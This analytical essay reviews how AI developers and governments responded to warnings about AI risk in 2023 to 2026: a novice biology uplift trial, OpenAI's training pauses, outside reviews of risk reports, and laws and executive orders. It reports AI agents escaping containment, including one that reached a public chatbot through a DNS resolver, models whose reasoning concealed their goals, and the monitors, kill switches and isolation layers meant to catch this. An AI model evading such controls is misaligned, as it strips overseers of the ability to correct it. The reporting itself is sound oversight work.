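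Better evidence about models of that period came nine months later. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices, run in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. One group could use AI models, and the other had only ordinary internet resources. Participants attempted tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic material, and the main measure was how many people completed a core set of these tasks.

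In the AI group, 5.2% did so (about four of 77 people), compared with 6.6% of the internet group (about five of 76), which is not a significant difference. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. For example, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, but chance could explain that gap too. When the researchers pooled the results, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI was a hindrance, to 2.62 times.

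The result counts against the more alarming reading of Anthropic's own test. Writing a good plan is evidently much easier than carrying it out, so a company that tests only plans may overestimate the danger from novices.

The trial does not show that the safeguards were a mistake, because so few people finished the core tasks that it could easily have missed a large effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The participants were also novices, and someone with laboratory training might make better use of a model's advice.

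Anthropic's decision would still have been reasonable when it was made, even if a larger trial had later found no benefit. Suppose the safeguards cost $50 million and would have prevented half the harm from an attack that did $100 billion of damage. By the threshold rule, they were worthwhile if the model had more than a one in 1,000 chance of leading to such an attack. In May 2025, Anthropic did not have the evidence to say with any confidence that the chance was lower than that.

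The trial provides even less evidence about later models. Developers had already replaced the models it tested by the time the results appeared, and a reassuring result for one model does not apply to a more capable successor. Researchers would need to repeat the trial regularly, which is difficult when each trial takes months and new models come out just as quickly.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

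OpenAI has interrupted its own work several times. On 20 July 2026, it disclosed that it had suspended staff access to a model built for long tasks. The model had misbehaved in ways the company's tests had not detected, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI designed new tests based on the failures and added monitoring before it restored limited access.

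Two larger pauses followed:

| | Announced in August | September |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The Hugging Face break-in, and early evidence that a model called Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity | An agent in training got around a block on internet access |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training and evaluation of the most capable models |
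| How long | Two weeks, though some other work stayed on hold | 20 September to 1 October |
| What changed | Stronger isolation and much wider monitoring | Two more independent barriers to the internet, and training without internet access |

*Reinforcement learning* is training in which a model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt shapes its later behaviour. OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August, but Kahn (2026) dates the pause to late July in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. The pause was only partial, since smaller training runs continued while the largest planned run remained on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

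The company also acted on Astra before it was sure of the danger. On 7 August it decided that Astra might be able to carry out Critical cyberattacks, and it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. Some training continued under the strictest security rules, while many other Astra jobs stayed paused until they could meet those rules. On 1 September, 25 days after the company required the extra monitoring, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold.

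In OpenAI's new monitoring system, automated detectors check a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which examine what the model has done. If these systems find a likely breach of an important security barrier, they alert staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If staff can't, they are expected to pause the work. In June, before this rule was in place, staff saw an alert and let the test continue.

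Monitoring takes a lot of computing power, about 20% as much as the work being monitored, by OpenAI's estimate. It may also miss a model that hides its intentions. Fortune (2026) cites research, including some from Anthropic, in which models' written reasoning did not always reflect their real goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

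The new system was soon tested. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. But the work did not stop for two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safety measures. That is five times the 30 minutes staff had under the August rule to rule out a false alarm. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) attributes part of the trouble to a failed kill switch.

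Kahn concludes that the August improvements were insufficient. They did not keep the agent off the internet, but they did make detection far quicker than in the Hugging Face case. The slow step in September was stopping the agent after someone had noticed it.

OpenAI said it would not resume training until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system against further attacks. It resumed on 1 October. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, METR and Redwood Research announced three weeks later that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

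In November, OpenAI described its current controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model in training works inside three layers of isolation, which OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break through. If monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. Staff can also use a central control system to stop a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. Researchers do not each have to build a stop function into their own programs, and 日本時事新聞 adds that output stops even if the control system breaks down. These changes directly address the delay in September, but the 35-second limit does not cover the time staff take to decide whether to give the order.

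A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Staff use is a large step because it gives the model access to the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages.

OpenAI has made less progress on defining the evidence that should allow training to continue. On 28 September, three days before training resumed, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on rules for these documents and described full safety cases as an aspiration. Engineers can write rigorous safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants, but each new level of AI capability may bring unexpected behaviour.

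The pauses also exposed a gap in the usual design of if-then commitments. Most thresholds concern what a model *can* do, but only the finding about Astra was of that kind. The other warnings came from what models had done. A company needs triggers for both capabilities and actions, and unauthorised internet access is a good trigger of the second kind because it is easier to define than "Critical" capability.

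### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic now relies partly on risk reports where it used to rely on its promise to pause, so the quality of those reports matters. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of misaligned actions by the company's models contributing to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

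METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. METR reached that view mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to give the models good aims. METR considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

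A safety rating that relies on a model's limited capability is less durable than it looks. Good safeguards might keep the next model safe too, but limited capability stops applying as a reason once models improve. The rating should lapse when a more capable model arrives, unless new evidence supports the rating.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These examples suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than a reader of that version would think. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some security details secret, but these omissions made the report more reassuring than the full evidence was.

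Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR the material behind these criticisms. It had also given METR the unredacted text of an earlier report, which METR (2026) reviewed in March. Anthropic disclosed embarrassing facts too, including a case, highlighted by Zvi Mowshowitz in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

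Outside review has since become more common. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The assessments have rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Assessors on site should be able to follow up suspicious details more easily than reviewers who receive a finished report, but they still need the company's consent to be there.

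### Who bears the cost of stopping

A company that makes an if-then commitment sets the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and pays for the pause. If the result is ambiguous, the company has a financial reason to decide the model is safe. Most of the harm from a wrong decision would fall on other people, as in the earlier example of the raincoat makers.

A long pause would set a company back much more than a short one. A company that made no progress for two weeks would fall behind its rivals by about 9% in the length of task its models could complete, if the rivals' models kept improving at the rate METR measured in November 2026. After six months, the rivals' models would handle tasks about three times as long. One of OpenAI's pauses lasted about two weeks and the other eleven days, and neither stopped all its work. These pauses are evidence that a company will accept a short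 delay after an alarming incident, but not that it would accept a long one.

OpenAI says even these measures brought "great cost and delays" to its research. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI is paying for the monitoring itself while it prepares to go public. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and argued that a company should stop for as long as it needs to reach a safety standard, rather than for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine but expected its strength to depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

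A company can also change its rules as a model nears a threshold. OpenAI began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework just as Astra reached the Critical level. It told reporters that the new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the framework dated from 2023, and rules should change as evidence arrives, so the timing alone is not suspicious. Whether a change tightens or loosens the rules matters more. OpenAI's August changes added requirements, whereas Anthropic's February change removed a penalty for failing to meet requirements.

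Anthropic responded to OpenAI's pause by saying that its own safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. This was not very convincing, because Anthropic had recently found that its models had also broken into real systems during tests. Its argument about competitors is stronger, because the danger remains if another company builds the same capability a few months later. Google DeepMind has similarly argued that securing a model does less good if rivals leave similar models poorly protected.

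Competition does not excuse every weakness in these policies. A company can define its thresholds clearly, let outsiders run some of the tests and publish its reasons for continuing without falling far behind anyone. It can also agree in advance that an independent reviewer must approve the end of a pause, which none of the three frameworks requires.

Even a company that did all this would control only its own models. Mehta notes that a trick for getting around one company's safeguards may also work on other companies' similar systems before any of them has finished its own review.

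## How governments have responded to warnings about AI

A government can make rules for every developer that wants to sell in its territory, whereas a company's safety policy covers only its own models. Since 2023 governments have responded to warnings about AI with declarations, laws, executive orders and voluntary agreements. Many of these impose no obligations, so counting them is a poor way to judge whether the response has been adequate.

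### Five tests of a response

Five questions help to judge how well a government has responded:

- *Specificity*: did the warning name a system, a harm and a way in which one could lead to the other?
- *Response lag*: how long did it take before a measure reduced the risk? A promise does not stop this clock, and neither does a law that has yet to take effect.
- *Binding force*: can anyone make a company comply?
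- *Checking*: does anyone outside the company find out whether it has complied?
- *Fit*: does the measure deal with the danger that the warning described?

Specificity is a quality of the warning, but it affects how much anyone can fairly expect of the government that received it.

Britain's 1931 asbestos rules responded to specific warnings and were legally binding, but they came decades late, did not cover many of the people at risk and were hardly enforced.

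A response can be adequate even if the warning later proves wrong, as long as the response made sense given the evidence at the time.

### Catastrophic risk from frontier AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies much of modern AI.

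These warnings came from experts but were not very specific. The letter called for a pause and the statement named a harm, but neither explained how a particular kind of system would cause a catastrophe. No government imposed the pause. Companies have since released many models stronger than GPT-4 without a catastrophe, so the letter probably set its threshold too low. Its complaint that developers could not reliably control their systems has held up better, as the Hugging Face break-in showed three years later.

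The main government responses since then fall into three groups: promises, laws and measures that officials have carried out.

| Date | Response | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | US order requiring developers to test the largest models and report the results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Promise |
| August 2025 | EU duties for the most capable general-purpose models | Law in force |
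| January 2026 | California's SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act | Laws in force |
| 2 June 2026 | US order on government access to models before release | Voluntary for companies |
| 12 June to 1 July 2026 | Forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models | Carried out, then lifted |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord with six companies | Promise |
| 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | The accord's first deadlines | Promises not yet due |
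| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | Law not yet in force |

The response lag depends on what counts as a measure that reduces the risk. President Biden's order came five months after the extinction statement and, according to the law firm Linklaters, imposed testing and reporting requirements. These gave officials information they would otherwise have lacked, but that information could reduce the risk only if somebody used it. President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after it was issued.

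Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England in November 2023. They accepted that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to study the risks together, but did not commit to any restrictions. The summit's most useful result was probably Britain's institute for testing AI models, now called the AI Security Institute. By December 2025 it had published research on more than 30 frontier systems, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Companies give the institute access voluntarily, so it can warn about a model but can't stop its release.

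### Laws in Europe and the American states

The EU's AI Act contains the first lasting legal duties aimed at this kind of risk. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before the warnings, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to test them, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect 26 months after the extinction statement. If the length of the tasks AI models could complete doubled every seven months, as METR's early data suggested, it grew about 13-fold in that time. The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules until August 2026.

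The Act does well on the other tests. It binds every company that offers such a model in the EU, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can demand documents and run its own tests on a model. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The Act is less suited to models that a company uses only internally, such as the prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in.

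In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing between job applicants. The rules were due to take effect in August 2026, and the proposal would delay most of them to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The duties on frontier models would stay in place, so the delay matters more for job applicants whom a faulty system might unfairly reject.

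After California's Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar for better evidence. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) recommended more transparency, outside assessments, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. It also found that evidence of AI's potential to help novices with biological and other weapons had grown since its March draft. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, 15 months after the veto.

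California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents. This makes a company's promises enforceable, but the company still decides what to promise. It can also change its plan if it publishes its reasons, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

The law is weaker on checking because it omits the outside assessments the experts had recommended. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion, about 30,000 times that amount (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Bad publicity or a lawsuit may well worry the company more than a fine.

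The future of state AI laws is also uncertain. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court.

### The June order and the withdrawn models

In April 2026 Anthropic launched a model called Mythos, whose skill at hacking alarmed officials in Washington and Brussels. On 1 June the European Commission confirmed that Anthropic had agreed to give it access to the model, as PPC Land, a trade news site, reported. The next day President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. He had withdrawn an earlier version over fears that it would make American companies less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

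The order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a system with three steps:

1. The government tests how good a model is at cyberattacks, using a classified benchmark.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
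3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners.

Companies can decline to take part, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. The order addresses hacking specifically but does little about other dangers. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at cyberattacks might never count as covered.

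Ten days later, on 12 June, the government acted without waiting for this system. It ordered Anthropic under export control law to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

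According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the jailbroken model found a few minor software flaws that were already known. Anthropic said other public models could find them too, and that the government had helped test Fable's safeguards before release.

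Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger. But the government had given the company no written evidence to answer, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government's response was a timely precaution or a false alarm. They also cannot tell how long the government took to respond, because they do not know when officials first heard of the jailbreak.

The withdrawal was binding and took effect at once, but it was poorly matched to the problem. The order targeted foreign nationals, while a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. It stopped American users too, but only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign ones. Officials could have asked for a fix to the safeguards or limits on the model's hacking abilities, either of which would have been less disruptive for a product with hundreds of millions of users. The government did lift the restriction within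 three weeks, far sooner than most of the provisional bans in this history.

Later that month OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to organisations that the government had vetted. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In early August officials reportedly finished the voluntary system created by the June order but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In November they were still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information, a technology news site.

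### The September accord

Public concern rose sharply in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had 175 million views, according to *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026). Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who still worked at Anthropic, put the risk above 10%.

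Governments reacted very differently. On 14 September the United Nations called for "urgent action" against "unprecedented risks", as AFP's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) reported. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he took such warnings seriously and called testing "good but clearly insufficient". He was more worried about cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons than about extinction, which he thought would require several unlikely steps. He hoped to bring countries together on the subject when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. President Trump called talk of AI risk a hoax and argued that slowing American companies would help China.

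Even so, on 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's name for AI) with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. Basu describes it as a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". For example, outsiders are to evaluate the companies' work and independent board members to supervise it. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", and Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

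On 4 October Trump announced a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. It adopted a charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported, and met the six companies on 3 December to agree dates:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
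|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form a team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance |

The accord largely addresses the behaviour that alarmed people about OpenAI's agents in the July break-in. The White House said the controls should make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

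The accord does less well on the other tests. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents were responsible for the break-in. The accord followed 70 days later, but the minimum standards are not due until 194 days after the disclosure. At the rate METR measured in November, the length of task that models can complete would more than triple in those 194 days. OpenAI had tightened its own controls in August, but not all of the accord's other signatories had had a similar incident to prompt them to do the same.

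The promises are also voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. An auditor the company chooses and pays may be reluctant to criticise it. Still, the dates are an improvement on the Bletchley Declaration, because on 1 January anyone can ask the six companies whether they have hired an auditor. A missed deadline would be a clear reason for Congress to act, and the accord mentions possible future laws.

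### Chatbots and vulnerable users

Warnings about chatbots that act as friends or partners were more specific from the start. They named a product, the people at risk and what might happen to them.

| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Italy orders the maker of Replika to stop processing Italian users' data | Measure carried out |
| March 2023 | A Belgian newspaper reports that a widow blames a chatbot for her husband's suicide | Allegation |
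| October 2024 | A Florida mother sues Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son | Allegation; the case was settled in 2026 |
| April 2025 | Italy fines Replika's maker €5 million | Finding that it broke data protection law |
| August 2025 | The parents of a 16-year-old who died in California sue OpenAI | Allegation |
| November 2025 and January 2026 | Laws on companion chatbots take effect in New York and California | Laws in force |
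| June and October 2026 | Florida and then eight more states sue OpenAI | Allegations |

Italy's data protection authority tested Replika, an app that offers users an artificial companion, after reading press reports about it. It found that the app had no real check on users' ages, gave children unsuitable replies and could affect the moods of emotionally fragile people. European data protection law already let the authority act, so it responded almost immediately, without waiting for a new law or for proof that anyone had been harmed.

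The Italian order was binding, and the authority followed up on it. In 2025 it found that the company had lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data and that its new age checks still had serious gaps. The fine was for these breaches of data law and does not prove that Replika made anyone ill. The order also addressed only part of the danger, since the Belgian man was an adult and no age check would have protected him.

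Restricting an AI companion can also harm its users. Replika's maker removed the app's erotic role play in the same month as the Italian order, and many users described something like grief at the change in their companions. It is unclear whether the order prompted the change, but a regulator worried about emotionally fragile users should expect some of them to suffer if a companion suddenly disappears.

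The lawsuits are harder to interpret. In the Florida case, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to the boy's death. OpenAI has denied responsibility in the California case. The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 allege that it presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

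A count of deaths among users cannot show whether ChatGPT contributes to suicides. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so if they were typical of the world's population, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. The coincidental deaths in Pittsburgh during the 1976 flu vaccinations posed the same problem. Transcripts are better evidence because they show what the chatbot wrote to a person in distress, but they cannot show what that person would have done without it.

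Lawmakers could require cheap safeguards without first settling whether chatbots had caused suicides. California's SB 243 obliges operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis line. If an operator knows that a user is a child, the chatbot must remind the child at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. The operator must also take steps to keep sexual images away from the child. The crisis procedure would be worth its small cost even if chatbots had caused no suicides, because it might help someone who was already in danger.

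Unlike the White House accord, SB 243 is binding. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must also report to the state how often they refer users to crisis services. But the protections for children apply only when the operator knows the user is a child, so an operator that does not check ages has fewer duties.

New York's law, the first of the two, still took effect 33 months after Italy's order. That is longer than the 26 months between the extinction statement and the EU's duties for frontier models, even though the warnings about chatbots were specific, the remedy was cheap, and there were identifiable victims with grieving families. Italy was quick mainly because its regulator already had the power to act.

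China issued rules for human-like AI services in April 2026, following separate rules on generative AI and on labelling its output. Like the American laws, these rules target a particular kind of product.

### Readiness in 24 countries

In November 2026, the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, published the broadest recent comparison of governments. Its researchers looked for public evidence of 130 facts about each of 24 countries, such as whether the country has a legal duty to report AI incidents. They grouped the facts into 22 indicators and gave each country one of five grades on each indicator, from S at the top to D. They treated S and A as signs of "relatively stable arrangements". The results cover laws and institutions as of 31 August 2026 and official actions since January 2024.

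| Area | Share of grades that were S or A | Most common arrangement | Least common arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 countries) | Resources and capacity to carry out policy (7) |
| Monitoring and response | 44% | Identifying signs of risk (16) | Registering AI systems and auditing their activity (6) |
| International coordination | 41% | Joining international bodies (14) | Sharing risk information and holding joint exercises (7) |
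| Verification | 36% | Disclosure by companies (10) | Reporting incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety | 34% | Safety research (11) | Controls on deployment (5) |
| Accountability | 27% | Rules for AI agents (about a third) | Governing data, supply chains and open models (5) |

Sixteen countries had good arrangements for noticing a danger, but only five had good arrangements for controlling how AI systems are deployed. Many governments would therefore hear a warning but have no practised way to act on it. Richer countries did better overall, though the eight upper-middle-income countries did about as well as the three poorer ones.

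One strength of the method is that a country often needs evidence of action as well as a rule to get a high grade. An A for incident reporting, for example, requires an official channel, a legal duty to report, and a published record of having received or dealt with an actual incident.

Other grades are too generous. A country can get an A for its laws if its parliament is considering a bill on AI and a regulator has opened an investigation into one product. Under the indicator for deployment controls, a country also gets credit when officials suspend a system, whether or not they had good reason, so the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models would count in America's favour.

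Missing evidence counts as a "no", so the grades partly measure how much a government publishes. The sample is not random and includes only three lower-income countries, Egypt, Ethiopia and India. Chinese technology companies such as Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent contributed to the report, although a Cambridge researcher, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, co-led the programme behind it. The report wisely gives no overall scores or ranking. Above all, the assessment measures preparation, so it cannot show whether a country responded to a particular warning in time or whether its actions reduced the danger.

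International bodies have adopted even fewer binding measures. In July 2026 a UN scientific panel released a preliminary report on AI, and governments held their first global dialogue on AI in Geneva. That month, 29 countries also signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. These bodies may help governments agree on the evidence, which is how the ozone negotiations began, but so far they have no restrictions to enforce.

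### Too late, aimed at the wrong thing or heavy-handed

Yoshua Bengio thinks governments have done far too little. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), he, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued that governments must be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, limit their autonomy and halt work on them if they show worrying abilities. Little of that exists in law. The EU can have a model taken off its market, but California's SB 53 provides for fines and does not let the state stop a release. In October 2026, Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier AI companies.

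The Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, reported Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% in its September 2026 newsletter. If that figure is even close to right, almost any measure that noticeably reduced the risk would be worth taking. But the estimate is one researcher's judgement, and there are no past cases to check it against. Hubinger considered current models low-risk.

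Even without his figure, the response looks late. The Hugging Face break-in was a specific warning, and more than four months later the American government's main answer was a set of promises. METR rated the risk from Anthropic's models as low mainly because their capability was limited. Their capability will not stay limited, so governments should use the time to prepare.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue for using that time differently. They accept that AI will be transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. But they expect people and organisations to adapt more slowly than the technology improves, and they expect this slower adaptation to set the pace of AI's effects. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence.

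A little-discussed part of the June executive order is a step in this direction. It told agencies to strengthen federal computer systems within 30 days. It also told them to set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. These measures are useful whether an attacker uses an American AI model, a Chinese one or none at all, and people can support them without agreeing on whether AI threatens human extinction. But the order only instructs agencies to act, so it should be judged by how many hospitals end up better protected.

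Resilience works best against harms that people can survive and learn from. A bank can restore its records after a cyberattack, but defences against an engineered pandemic might fail the first time they were needed. That is a reason to restrict the few most dangerous capabilities as well. Restriction and resilience require different powers and mostly draw on different money.

Other critics say that government action has been opaque or excessive. In October 2026 a Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argued that the June order and the pressure on companies amounted to licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress, on the left, also calls the system "voluntary" in name only. By the end of that summer, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the more business-friendly Foundation for American Innovation, had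 described it as an involuntary system for approving models in advance. Axios' *AI+ Government* called it a "shadow AI policy" that shapes the industry without spelling out any rules.

Some critics also question the government's motives. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* points out that the administration had been feuding with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and suggests that the withdrawal was partly meant to punish the company. Nobody has shown this, but the suspicion is hard to dismiss when the government gives no reasons, and the next company to receive such an order may think it political even when the danger is real. Stratfor warns that unpredictable limits on American models could also help Chinese rivals win customers.

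The charges that the US government acted too late and that it acted too heavily can both be true. It had no law that let officials examine a dangerous model, explain their concerns and order a proportionate remedy. When officials became alarmed in June, they used export controls, which Congress designed to keep technology away from foreigners. Because they had few ordinary rules to use, the emergency measure was cruder than it needed to be.

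Anthropic itself says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. The EU's powers come closest to this, because the Commission can test a model before deciding whether to require its withdrawal, and a company can challenge the decision in court. A similar American law could set a short deadline for officials to state their evidence, let an independent reviewer see any secret evidence, and make the restriction expire unless officials renew it. Congress would have to pass such a law before the next emergency for it to help.
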